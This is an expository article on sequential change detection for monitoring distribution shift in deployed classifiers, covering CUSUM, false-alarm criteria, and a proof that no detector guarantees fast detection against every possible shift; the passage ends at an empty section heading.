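# Can a shift detector guarantee fast detection when any distribution change is allowed?

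## What a shift detector promises

A shift detector is a rule that processes observations one at a time and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have changed. Statisticians usually call the subject sequential, or quickest, change detection. It grew out of industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and most of its classical theory dates from the 1950s to the 1970s. Its traditional uses include radar, navigation systems and air-pollution monitoring. Operators of machine learning models now use it too, because a model trained on one distribution may perform badly on another.

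Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on chest scans and then replaces its scanner. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) list a new imaging scanner among the events that can make incoming data stop resembling the training data. Confirmed diagnoses often arrive late or never, so a fall in accuracy can stay hidden for a long time. However, the hospital can immediately compute a number from each scan, such as the classifier's confidence, and watch those numbers. It then needs to know how many scans will pass before the alarm, and for which changes that delay can be guaranteed.

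No detector that keeps false alarms rare has a useful bound on detection delay that holds for every possible distribution change. Useful bounds specify which changes they cover. Understanding such a bound, or judging whether it covers a reasonable set of changes, requires a few definitions and one classical result.

### The change-point model

The standard model has a sequence of observations X₁, X₂, X₃, … and an unknown number ν. The first ν observations are independent draws from the pre-change distribution P, and the rest are independent draws from the post-change distribution Q. If nothing changes, ν is infinite. In the hospital, Xₙ is the confidence score of the nth scan, and ν is the number of the last scan from the old machine. The model is an idealisation, because two scans of the same patient are not independent, and a camera lens that slowly degrades has no single moment at which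 the distribution changes from P to Q.

Formally, a detector is a stopping rule, meaning that whether it raises the alarm at observation n can depend only on X₁ to Xₙ. The alarm goes off at observation T, with T infinite if it never does. An alarm at or before ν is false. If the alarm comes after ν, the detection delay is T − ν, the number of observations between the shift and the alarm.

For a classifier it matters what has shifted, and the usual vocabulary has three terms.

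- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone. The new scanner produces grainier images, but a given image still points to the same diagnosis.
- **Label shift** is a change in the class frequencies alone. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, while pneumonia scans look as they always did.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. A revised diagnostic guideline assigns a different label to the same image.

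The distance between P and Q also matters, and two measures of it are common in this field. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If P is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and Q is N(1,1), the event that separates them best is "the observation exceeds 0.5". This event has probability 0.31 under P and 0.69 under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.38.

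Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(q(X)/p(X)) when X comes from Q, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It measures the average evidence, in natural-log units, that one post-change observation gives against the pre-change distribution. For N(0,1) and N(θ,1) it equals θ²/2, so it is 0.5 when θ is 1. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A shift with a tiny KL divergence therefore changes the probability of every event by only a tiny amount.

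### Two limits on false alarms

A detector that always raises an alarm at the first observation has almost no delay, so a delay figure is meaningless without a limit on false alarms. There are two common ways to set this limit.

The average run length, γ, is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the hospital takes 500 scans a day, a γ of 10,000 means a false alarm about once every twenty days. The false-alarm probability, α, is the probability that the detector ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. With α at 0.05, at least nineteen in twenty such hospitals would never see a false alarm, however long they ran the detector.

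These promises differ in kind. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that an α below one leaves some probability of never stopping, which makes the average run length infinite. A finite average run length therefore makes a false alarm certain eventually. They consider α the right criterion where a false alarm is unacceptable, and γ the right one where an operator can tolerate an occasional mistake. A hospital can probably use γ if an alarm triggers a ten-minute check, but α looks better if the alarm takes the classifier out of service.

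A γ guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an average can hide early alarms. Suppose a rule tosses a coin at the first observation, raises the alarm on heads, and otherwise waits until observation 19,999. Its average run length is exactly 10,000, but half of its users get a false alarm immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, constructs a more troubling example, in which a detector meets the run-length requirement almost exactly and has a worst-case delay of at most two observations, although no method can accumulate evidence for the shift at a positive rate. Ramdas rules out such cases by also requiring that the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations be at most n/γ. With γ at 10,000, that allows at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 scans.

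*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) offers an intermediate promise by capping the probability of a false alarm within any window of a chosen length, such as 30 days. This may be the easiest promise to reason about for a hospital that reviews its systems monthly, though most delay theory uses γ or α.

### Worst-case delay

The expected delay depends on when the shift comes and on the data just before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, their survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, that no detector has the smallest expected delay at every possible ν, subject to a given γ. Theorists therefore minimize the worst-case expected delay, which has two standard definitions.

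Lorden's criterion, from 1971, is the largest expected delay over all shift times and all histories of the data before the shift. It includes the case where the hospital's last scores from the old scanner happened to leave the detector as far from an alarm as possible. Moshe Pollak's criterion, from 1985, is milder. It averages the delay over histories with no false alarm before the shift, then takes the largest average over all shift times. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) notes that Pollak's figure is never larger than Lorden's.

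Pollak's criterion is milder than Lorden's but proved harder to optimise. In 1986, George Moustakides found the exact optimum under Lorden's criterion for known P and Q. General results for Pollak's criterion held only in the limit of large γ until *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterised the optimum at every finite γ.

### CUSUM, step by step

The optimal rule under Lorden's criterion is cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It is one of the simplest rules, and it requires knowing both P and Q in advance.

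1. For each new observation, compute its evidence for the shift, Zₙ = ln(q(Xₙ)/p(Xₙ)). This is positive when Xₙ is more likely under Q than under P.
2. Add the evidence to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it has gone negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as Wₙ reaches a threshold a.

For a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1) the evidence is just Xₙ − 0.5. Here is the arithmetic for six invented scores.

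| Observation | Score Xₙ | Evidence Zₙ | Running total Wₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The reset in step 2 lets CUSUM respond quickly after a long period without a shift, because it keeps the total from falling below zero. Before the shift, each scan adds −0.5 on average, so without the reset the total after 1,000 scans would be near −500. Each post-shift scan adds only 0.5 on average, so the total would take another 1,000 scans to return to zero. Wₙ also equals the largest total of evidence over all possible starting points, or zero if every such total is negative, so CUSUM in effect tests every candidate shift time at once.

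Lorden's argument shows that a threshold of ln γ is enough to keep false alarms to at most one per γ observations on average. If nothing has changed, the evidence from any given starting point has probability at most 1/γ of ever reaching ln γ. Over a long run, then, on average at most one starting point in γ yields evidence that reaches the threshold. If the detector restarts after every false alarm, each false alarm requires at least one new starting point of this kind, so false alarms are no more frequent than these starting points.

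The delay follows almost at once. After the shift, each observation adds the KL divergence on average, so the total reaches ln γ after roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / KL

observations. Lorden also proved the harder half, that no detector with an average run length of at least γ can have a smaller worst-case delay, to first order, as γ grows. Moustakides later removed the "to first order". If one tunes the threshold so that the average run length is exactly γ, CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ.

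### The law in numbers

The shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1) has a KL divergence of 0.5. With γ at 10,000, ln γ is 9.21, so the law gives a delay of about 18 observations. At 500 scans a day, the detector would alert the hospital to the new scanner in about an hour.

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, numerically solved integral equations to compute CUSUM's worst-case delay for this shift and three smaller ones. The table compares their figures for γ = 10,000 with the law.

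| Post-change mean θ | KL divergence | ln γ / KL | Computed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18.4 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 73.7 | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

In the first row, the gap comes mostly from the threshold. The value ln γ = 9.2 is safe but higher than necessary. Moustakides and Lorden's successors can use a lower one, since a threshold of about 7.4 is enough here for an average run length of 10,000. The gap in the last two rows has a different cause. The law describes a fixed shift as γ grows, and a γ of 10,000 is far too small for a shift of 0.01.

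A useful baseline for the last row is a rule that raises the alarm with probability 1/10,000 at each observation, regardless of the data. Its average run length and expected delay are both 10,000, whatever the shift. For a shift of 0.01, the best possible detector, given both distributions, only reduces the expected delay to 5,637.

Strengthening false-alarm protection by raising γ from 10,000 to a million adds only ln 100 / 0.5, or about 9 observations, to the delay for the shift of size 1 in the table. Small shifts add much more delay, because halving θ quadruples ln γ / KL. An operator who wants a better delay bound will usually gain much more by ruling out small shifts than by lowering γ.

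### What α costs over time

The worst-case delay depends on how long the detector has already been running under α, but not under γ. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) notes that the probability of a false alarm from CUSUM with a fixed threshold tends to one as the monitoring period grows. To keep that probability below α forever, a detector must need more evidence to raise an alarm as time passes.

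Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this, even one built with full knowledge of P and Q. They divide the stretch from observation t to observation 2t into about t/d windows of d observations each. The windows' false-alarm probabilities cannot add up to more than α, so at least one window has a false-alarm probability of no more than about αd/t. If the shift comes at the start of that window, a fast detector must raise the alarm inside it with some substantial probability q. But the d new observations supply only d × KL units of evidence on average, and raising the alarm probability from αd/t to q takes roughly q × ln(t/(αd)) units, so d has to grow with the logarithm of t.

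In its exact form, the theorem covers every detector with false-alarm probability at most α. For every large t, there is a shift time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least

((1 − α)²/4) × ln(t/α) / KL,

minus a term of much smaller order. The constant in front is not the best possible. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas obtain ln ν / KL as the optimal delay to first order when the shift comes late. For the shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), each tenfold increase in the time already monitored then costs an extra ln 10 / 0.5, or 4.6 observations.

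With a small change to CUSUM, the detection delay grows only logarithmically with the number of observations before the shift. Huang and Veeravalli let the threshold at observation n rise as ln(ζ(r) × nʳ/α), where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/kʳ over all positive whole numbers k. This gives each starting point k a share of the false-alarm budget proportional to 1/kʳ, and the shares add up to α. With r = 2 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 12.7 at observation 100 and 21.9 at observation 10,000. If each observation adds 0.5 units of evidence, the delay is roughly 25 observations for an early shift and 44 for a late one.

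The unavoidable delay is therefore modest, but detectors in actual use can take much longer because their statistics fall while there is no shift and must recover after one occurs. CUSUM's reset prevents this problem. Liu and colleagues simulated a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1) with α = 0.05, using detectors that know neither distribution and work from 1,000 reference observations. An earlier method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unshifted observations. Their own method, which in effect restarts at every observation, caught 90% of the late shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method. To interpret a delay figure under α-control, a buyer needs to know how long the detector had been running before the shift.

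### Shift classes, uniform and pointwise guarantees

All the delay figures so far are for a single known Q. The hospital does not know how the next scanner will change its scores, so it needs a guarantee that covers a set of possible changes. A shift class is the set of post-change distributions, and patterns of change over time, that a guarantee covers.

As an example, Shin and colleagues monitor the point difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game, starting from a poor season. They assume that the average difference is at most −1 before the shift and above 1 after it, and that no single game differs by more than 80 points. They assume nothing else about the distributions. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their detector raises the alarm in early 2015, some months after LeBron James rejoined the team. An improvement from −1 to 0 would not meet these assumptions,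 so their analysis doesn't bound the delay in detecting it.

Given a class, a delay guarantee can take two forms, and they differ only in the order of two phrases.

- **Uniform:** there is a bound such that, for every shift in the class, the delay stays below it.
- **Pointwise:** for every shift in the class, there is a bound that the delay stays below.

The hospital can plan with the uniform version's single number, but the pointwise version gives a different number for each shift, and nobody knows in advance which shift will occur.

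Normal distributions illustrate the difference between a uniform and a pointwise guarantee. Let P be N(0,1), and let the class contain every N(θ,1) with θ of at least 0.5. A CUSUM detector designed for θ = 0.5 treats larger scores as stronger evidence of a shift, so a larger θ can only shorten the delay. The computed delay of 48.6 observations at γ = 10,000 is therefore an upper bound for the entire class, which makes the guarantee uniform. If the class instead includes every θ above zero, Lorden showed that a single detector, designed without knowledge of θ, can achieve a delay of about 2 ln γ / θ² for each θ as γ grows. This delay is finite for each θ but increases without limit as θ approaches zero, so the guarantee is only pointwise.

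Published results are not always labeled as pointwise or uniform. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) treats bounded observations whose mean is at most some value m before the shift and above m after it. For every post-change distribution Q in that class, the delay divided by ln γ tends to the best possible constant, which is one over the smallest KL divergence between Q and any permitted pre-change distribution. This is a strong theorem, but it is pointwise. If the post-change mean is barely above m, that smallest divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero and the delay correspondingly long. In Ramdas's notation, the subscript in O_Q(ln γ) shows that the constant depends on Q.

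## Why no detector is fast against every shift

The hospital cannot get a useful uniform guarantee that covers every possible change in its scores. If the pre-change distribution P is continuous, every detector with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case expected delay of at least γ. A rule that ignores the data also achieves a worst-case delay of γ, so using the data cannot improve the guarantee when any change is allowed.

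Some shifts are too small to detect in time. An operator can exclude these by setting a minimum size, but that still doesn't guarantee fast detection, because for any given detector, some large shifts have a pattern too fine for it to detect.

### Shifts that are too small

For a shift from N(0,1) to N(δ,1) with γ = 10,000, ln γ / KL rises from 18 observations at δ = 1 to 1,842 at δ = 0.1 and 184,207 at δ = 0.01. The last figure is far above γ, even though a rule that ignores the data has an expected delay of only γ.

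The lower-bound proof in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* shows where the formula fails. Like Liu and colleagues' argument for α, it divides time into blocks, here of f observations each, with f slightly below ln γ / KL. The probabilities of reaching each block without an alarm add up to at least γ/f, while the probabilities of a false alarm in each block add up to 1. So in at least one block, the probability of a false alarm, given no earlier alarm, is at most f/γ. Raising this probability to nearly 1 takes about ln γ units of evidence.

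When δ is 1, f/γ is about 0.002, and the argument works well. The ratio rises to 0.18 when δ is 0.1 and to 18 when δ is 0.01, where it no longer restricts the probability it is meant to bound. When δ is 0.01, γ would have to exceed about 250,000 before the formula even gave a delay shorter than γ.

A more direct argument covers the smallest shifts. The KL divergence of m shifted observations from m unshifted ones is mδ²/2, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most δ√m/2. A shift of δ = 0.01 therefore raises any detector's probability of an alarm in the first 1,000 observations by at most 0.16, and a shift of δ = 0.001 raises it by at most 0.016. As δ shrinks, the detector's behaviour over any fixed number of observations approaches its behaviour without a shift, so the wait for an alarm approaches the wait for a false alarm.

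Many operators will not mind slow detection of tiny shifts, since a change of 0.01 standard deviations in a confidence score probably harms no patient. They would naturally set a minimum size and ask for fast detection of every larger shift.

### Large shifts with a fine pattern

Let the pre-change data be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. This covers every continuous P, because one can replace each observation by the probability that P gives to smaller values, and the result is uniform before the shift. After the shift, let the density be

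1 + sin(2πnx),

where n is a positive whole number. With n = 1, observations become more common in the left half of the interval and rarer in the right half. With n = 1,000, the density has a thousand narrow peaks separated by a thousand narrow troughs.

All these shifts are equally large. For every n, an observation falls under a peak with probability 0.5 before the shift and 0.818 after it, so the total variation distance is 1/π, or about 0.318. The KL divergence is also the same for every n, at 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. With γ at 10,000, a CUSUM detector designed for the right n would raise the alarm after about ln γ / KL = 30 observations.

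For any fixed detector with an average run length of at least γ, the expected delay rises to at least γ as n grows. The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose that the shift comes before the first observation, so that ν = 0 and the delay equals the alarm time T. Cap the alarm time at some number m. The capped time, min(T, m), depends only on the first m observations, so write it as g(x₁, …, xₘ).
2. With no shift, the expected capped time is the integral of g over all values of x₁ to xₘ between 0 and 1. With the shift, it is the integral of g multiplied by (1 + sin(2πnx₁)) × … × (1 + sin(2πnxₘ)).
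3. Multiply out the brackets. One term is 1, and it gives back the expected capped time with no shift. Each of the other 2ᵐ − 1 terms contains at least one sine.
4. As n grows, the integral of g times each of these sine terms tends to zero. This is the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma. The sine alternates between positive and negative so quickly that g has almost the same average under both signs, and the contributions cancel.
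5. The expected capped time therefore tends to its no-change value. The true delay is at least the capped one, so the largest expected delay over all n is at least the no-change average of min(T, m). This holds for every m, and as m grows that average rises to the average run length, which is at least γ.

The proof covers any detector, including a neural network that processes the whole history. Using random numbers does not help a detector, because one can average g over them first. The bound holds for both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria because each takes the largest delay over all shift times, including ν = 0.

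The same argument gives a worse result for a detector with false-alarm probability α. For any deadline m, the probability of an alarm by observation m tends to its no-change value, which is at most α. If α is 0.05, some sine shift therefore goes undetected through observation m with probability at least 0.94, or any other value below 0.95. Because m can be as large as we like, the worst-case expected delay is infinite.

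Wang and Janson (2020), in *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*, use this sine family to show that no test with a fixed false-alarm probability keeps its power as n grows. Their total variation of 2/π is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation as defined here. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in their review *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, credit Lucien Le Cam (1973) and Andrew Barron (1989) with the underlying result that every test has only trivial power over a set of densities defined only by a minimum total variation distance.

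Requiring a larger minimum shift doesn't help either. Suppose that after the shift every observation falls in a comb of n evenly spaced, equally wide teeth that together cover 1% of the interval. The total variation distance is then 0.99. A detector designed for the right comb gains ln 100 units of evidence from each observation and reaches ln 10,000 after two. But the proof requires only that the density after the shift oscillate faster and faster around an average of 1, so as n grows, any fixed detector has an expected delay of γ or more.

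Such shifts can occur in practice. If a software update starts rounding the hospital's confidence scores to six decimal places, the total variation distance between the new distribution and the old continuous one is 1, the largest possible. Someone who prints the scores would see the change immediately. Most detectors would miss it, and most operators would prefer that, because the rounding probably affects no diagnosis.

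The Kolmogorov test, a standard check of whether data follow a given distribution, can miss a fine pattern. It measures the largest gap, over all x, between the fraction of observations below x and the fraction expected under P. Ermakov (2020), in *On uniform consistency of nonparametric tests II*, restates the known result that the test fails when the largest gap between the true distribution and P, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, tends to zero. For the sine shift, this gap is 1/(πn), because each peak is followed by a trough that cancels it. With 10,000 observations and n = 1,000, the product is 0.03, while the test's usual 5% threshold is about 1.36.

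For each detector, the theorem gives an n whose sine shift defeats it, but that n depends on the detector. For any fixed n, some detector finds the shift in about 30 observations. A pointwise guarantee is therefore still possible, and only the uniform guarantee fails.

### The best worst-case detector is a clock

A clock that raises an alarm at every γ-th observation has an average run length of exactly γ and a delay of at most γ. By the theorem, no detector does better in the worst case. The clock is therefore optimal for the unrestricted class under Lorden's criterion, just as CUSUM is optimal for a known P and Q.

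The clock also meets Ramdas's stricter condition on early false alarms. Unlike the coin-tossing rule, it doesn't rely on a loophole in the average run length.

For the hospital, with 500 scans a day and γ at 10,000, the clock means inspecting the classifier every twenty days. If the shift is equally likely to occur at any time between inspections, the average wait is ten days. No analysis of the scores can improve on the twenty-day guarantee without an assumption about how the scores might change.

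CUSUM is still worth using, because it is far faster than the clock for the shifts it is designed to find. An operator can combine the two by scheduling an inspection every 2γ observations and running CUSUM between inspections with a threshold of ln(2γ). The probability of a CUSUM false alarm within the first j observations is then at most j/(2γ), and adding up the probabilities of no alarm shows that the combined average run length is still at least γ. The worst-case delay is at most 2γ for any shift. For a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), the higher threshold adds only ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 observations, to CUSUM's delay.

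### A random shift is enough

In the proof, n depends on the detector, but a random n chosen without knowing anything about the detector also works. The limit therefore matters even when nobody has studied the detector and picked a shift to defeat it.

Draw n at random from N possible values, and then generate m observations from the density with that n. To compare the result with m uniform observations, use the chi-square distance, which is the no-change average of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of the two densities. It is convenient here because the average of r² splits into a sum over pairs of frequencies. A frequency paired with itself contributes 1.5ᵐ, since the average of (1 + sin)² over the interval is 1.5. Two different frequencies contribute 1, since the average of their product is exactly 1. Of the N² pairs, N are of a frequency with itself, so the chi-square distance is

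(1.5ᵐ − 1) / N.

The total variation distance is at most half the square root of this. The table gives the values for N = 10⁸.

| Observations m | Chi-square distance | Total variation at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000006 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.0019 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

After 30 observations, a detector designed for the right n would typically be raising the alarm. For any detector designed without knowledge of n, the probability of an alarm is at most 0.022 higher than if nothing had changed. This bound holds for all such detectors because the calculation does not depend on how the detector works.

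Not knowing n only about triples the delay in this example. A detector can average the likelihood ratio over all 10⁸ frequencies. The average is at least one 10⁸th of the ratio for the true n, so the detector needs an extra ln 10⁸, or 18.4, units of evidence. Its delay is then about (9.2 + 18.4)/0.307, or 90 observations. For sine shifts alone to delay such a detector by 1,000 observations, N would have to exceed roughly 10¹²⁹, and no instrument records data that finely. If sine shifts were the only hard ones to detect, it would be reasonable to treat the theorem as having little practical importance.

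### Le Cam's mixture argument

Less regular shifts are also hard to detect, even at a far coarser resolution. We can find them with an argument of Le Cam's, of which the random sine is one instance. A test's worst result over a class of shifts is at least as bad as its average result, however we weight the members. That average is the test's result against a single mixture, which draws one member of the class at random with those weights and generates all the data from it. If some mixture is close to the no-change distribution, every test does badly against at least one member.

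*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the modern statement of the limit on a test's errors. A test's worst-case probability of a false alarm plus its worst-case probability of a miss is at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between any mixture of no-change distributions and any mixture of shifted ones. A test that ignores the data has a total of 1.

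The converse also holds. In 1955 Charles Kraft, crediting Le Cam, showed that if the smallest such distance is above zero, some test does better than ignoring the data. His result requires all the distributions to have densities with respect to one common measure. Larsson and colleagues remove this condition by also counting certain limits of mixtures. So when no test can separate a shift class from the no-change data within m observations, the reason is always a mixture or a limit of mixtures.

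The mixture has to resemble normal data over the whole stretch of observations, not just at each observation separately. Larsson and colleagues illustrate this by comparing uniform data with an unknown constant. For example, a sensor whose normal readings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 might freeze at some value in that range. A detector cannot identify the fault from one reading, because a frozen value drawn at random looks exactly like a normal reading, but it can be certain after two, because independent uniform readings never coincide. The mixture of frozen values therefore stays close to normal data for only one observation, and a shift that is hard to detect must avoid such obvious repetition.

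The following construction does so. Divide the interval into k equal cells and group neighbouring cells into pairs. In each pair, toss a coin to choose one cell, raise its density to 1 + 2/π, and lower the other's to 1 − 2/π. The total variation distance from uniform is again 1/π, whatever the coins show. A detector designed for the actual coin tosses would need about 42 observations at γ = 10,000. For the mixture over all coin tosses, the chi-square distance after m observations is at most

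exp(m² (2/π)⁴ / k) − 1.

With k = 10⁸ cells and m = 1,000 observations, this is 0.0016, and the total variation distance is at most 0.02. The random sine with 10⁸ frequencies reached that level after 30 observations because it has far fewer possible shifts than the coins, which can produce 2^50,000,000 patterns.

The finite precision of computers does not solve the hospital's problem either. A standard 64-bit number can represent about 9 × 10¹⁵ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. If each value is a cell, the total variation distance stays below about 0.02 for more than 9 million observations, or about fifty years of scans.

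Le Cam showed in 1973 that tests cannot separate the centre of an L1 ball of densities from the rest of the ball. *On uniformly consistent nonparametric tests* (Ermakov, 2023) gives an exact condition for when restricting the allowed changes removes this problem in a related family of classes. It starts with a bounded convex set of density changes, with the unchanged density in its interior and distances measured in Lₚ for p of at least 2. It then removes a small ball around the unchanged density, so that every remaining change has a minimum size. As the sample grows, a test can cover the whole remaining class while the minimum size shrinks to zero if and only if the original set is relatively compact, meaning that for any tolerance, a finite list of changes comes within that tolerance of every change in the set.

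The sine family is an example of a class that is not compact. Any two of its members are at distance 1 in L2, so any finite list of densities leaves some member more than, say, 0.4 away from everything on the list. Limiting how steeply the density may vary would exclude the high frequencies, and such smoothness limits are a common way to make a class manageable.

### Power in only a few directions

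The mixture argument shows that any given test must miss some shifts. In a 2000 paper on goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether data follow a specified distribution, Arnold Janssen proved that the power of any such test is almost flat except along a finite number of directions, so a test can find only a few kinds of small shift. Sepehri (2016), in *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups*, explains an earlier version of this result, from 1995, that quantifies the limit.

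A direction is a pattern of change h(x) with mean 0 and variance 1 under P. The shifted density, relative to P, is 1 + t × h(x)/√m, where m is the sample size and t sets the strength of the shift. Dividing by √m keeps the total evidence roughly constant as the sample grows. For small t, a test with false-alarm probability α has power of about α + ct²/2, where the curvature c measures how well the test responds to that direction. If the test's power never falls below α, Janssen's bound limits the sum of its squared curvatures, over any set of mutually uncorrelated directions, to less than 2α(1 − α).

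With α = 0.05, the total is 0.095. The best two-sided test for a single direction has a curvature of about 0.23, which squares to 0.052, so a test can perform this well in only one direction. It can have half that curvature in at most seven directions, and a tenth of it in at most about 180. The sine waves with n = 1, 2, 3, … are infinitely many uncorrelated directions, so any test must be nearly useless against almost all of them.

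Every general-purpose test is therefore more sensitive to some shifts than to others, whether or not its designer intended this. Sepehri, for example, applied four tests to samples of 200 to check whether several procedures for generating random 51-dimensional rotations produced uniform ones. One of his own tests, based on the eigenvalues of each rotation matrix, was the best at detecting non-uniformity in Kac's random walk. But that test and two older ones had no power against a single round of a newer, faster sampler. The fourth test, which compares the matrices in pairs, rejected uniformity there only 17% of the time at a 5% false-alarm level.

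Sepehri also proves that both of his new tests are consistent, meaning that against any fixed departure of the kind each is built to detect, the power tends to 1 as the sample grows. This does not contradict Janssen's bound, because consistency holds for each departure separately and does not give one sample size that is large enough for all of them. Proving that a test is "consistent against all alternatives" therefore does not bound its detection delay.

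### When the data take finitely many values

If each observation can take only k different values, a uniform guarantee does exist. For a minimum total variation distance of ε, the number of observations needed to test for a change from a known P is, up to a constant factor, about

√k / ε².

In their review, Balakrishnan and Wasserman credit this rate to Liam Paninski (2008) and to Gregory and Paul Valiant (2017). A test cannot work with far fewer observations, because the chi-square distance in the coin-toss construction stays small until m is comparable to √k / ε². Surprisingly, with a million possible values, a test can find a large shift after a few thousand observations, when most of the values have never appeared.

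It can do this by counting how often values repeat. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) proposes a modified chi-square test that achieves the rate. When P is uniform over the k values, the statistic is k times the sum, over all values, of (Xᵢ − m/k)² − Xᵢ, where Xᵢ is the number of times value i appears among the m observations. Without a shift, this has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about m√(2k). A shift of size ε makes some values more common than others, so repeats become more frequent and the mean rises to at least 4m²ε². Because this bound grows with m² and the standard deviation only with m, the mean exceeds the standard deviation once m passes about 0.35 × √k / ε². Reliable detection takes a multiple of that number of observations.

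Continuous scores would never repeat, so a detector could also catch the update that rounds the hospital's scores to six decimal places by looking for exact repeats. If the rounded scores are spread evenly over the million possible values, the first repeat should appear after about 1,250 scans.

Applying the test to successive blocks of m observations, with a false-alarm probability of m/γ per block, gives a detector with an average run length of at least γ. If the test catches every shift of size ε or more with probability at least one half in each fully shifted block, the expected delay is at most three blocks for all such shifts. The usefulness of this uniform guarantee depends heavily on k. The table gives √k / ε² for ε = 0.1 without the constant factor, so the figures show only orders of magnitude.

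| Possible values k | √k / ε² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 316 |
| 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Once the number of values k reaches 10,000, the guarantee is no better than that of a clock with γ = 10,000. As k grows without limit, so does the required number of observations, which agrees with the theorem for continuous data.

The effective k can be smaller than the number of possible values. Balakrishnan and Wasserman show that the difficulty depends on how P spreads its probability. If nearly all of it falls on s values, then s replaces k in the rate, even when the number of possible values is infinite. A hospital that monitors diagnosis codes may have tens of thousands of possible codes, but if fifty of them account for almost every patient, the problem is about as hard as one with k = 50.

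An operator with continuous scores can make k small by sorting the scores into bins. The guarantee then covers only shifts that move at least ε of the probability from some bins to others. With ten equal bins and the sine shift at n = 10, each bin contains one peak and one trough, so its probability stays at 0.1. A detector that uses only the bin counts cannot find this shift, however long it runs.

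## How to read a claim that a detector works for any shift

Some published detectors come with a theorem that covers every possible shift. These theorems are compatible with the limit because they are pointwise, meaning that the shift is fixed first and then another quantity grows without bound, such as the average run length γ, the amount of clean data or the sample size. Before relying on such a theorem, an operator needs to know which quantity has to grow and how large it has to get.

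When the pre-change distribution P is known, Ramdas makes the strongest claim. For all the usual kinds of data, including numbers, vectors and images, a single detector built without knowledge of the post-change distribution Q achieves a delay of ln γ / KL for every fixed Q other than P, to first order as γ grows. CUSUM achieves the same delay but requires Q in advance. Ramdas adds that the limits are "pointwise in Q; no uniformity over Q is asserted". Bhattacharyya and Ramdas reach the same formula without requiring P either, for any fixed pair of distributions with finite positive KL divergence. Both results use a testing method that treats evidence as money won in a series of bets.

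### Testing by betting

We can picture a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets that the data have changed. Each observation multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor that must be nonnegative and must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. Any quantity that meets these two conditions is an e-value. The classic example is the likelihood ratio q(X)/p(X), whose average under P is exactly 1.

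Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. Without a shift, every bet is fair or worse, so the average wealth on quitting is still at most 1, and the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. By the same argument, known as Ville's inequality, a detector that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, however long it runs.

To control the average run length instead, Shin and colleagues introduced the e-detector. This is a nonnegative statistic whose average, at whatever moment one decides to stop, is at most the average number of observations so far, provided nothing has changed. The simplest way to build one is to hand the gambler a fresh unit before every observation:

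Mₙ = factor × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off at time T, when Mₙ first reaches γ. By then the gambler has received T units and holds at least γ. Fair bets cannot return more on average than the gambler put in, so T must average at least γ. The gambler receives only n units in the first n observations, so by the same reasoning the probability of a false alarm in that time is at most n/γ. Replacing Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1 gives CUSUM's statistic, before taking logarithms.

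The argument uses only the rule about averages from P, so a bet that is fair under many distributions controls false alarms under all of them. In the basketball example, the point difference X averages at most −1 before the shift and never falls below −80. The factor 1 + (X + 1)/100 is positive and averages at most 1 under every distribution that meets these two conditions.

### One detector for every fixed shift

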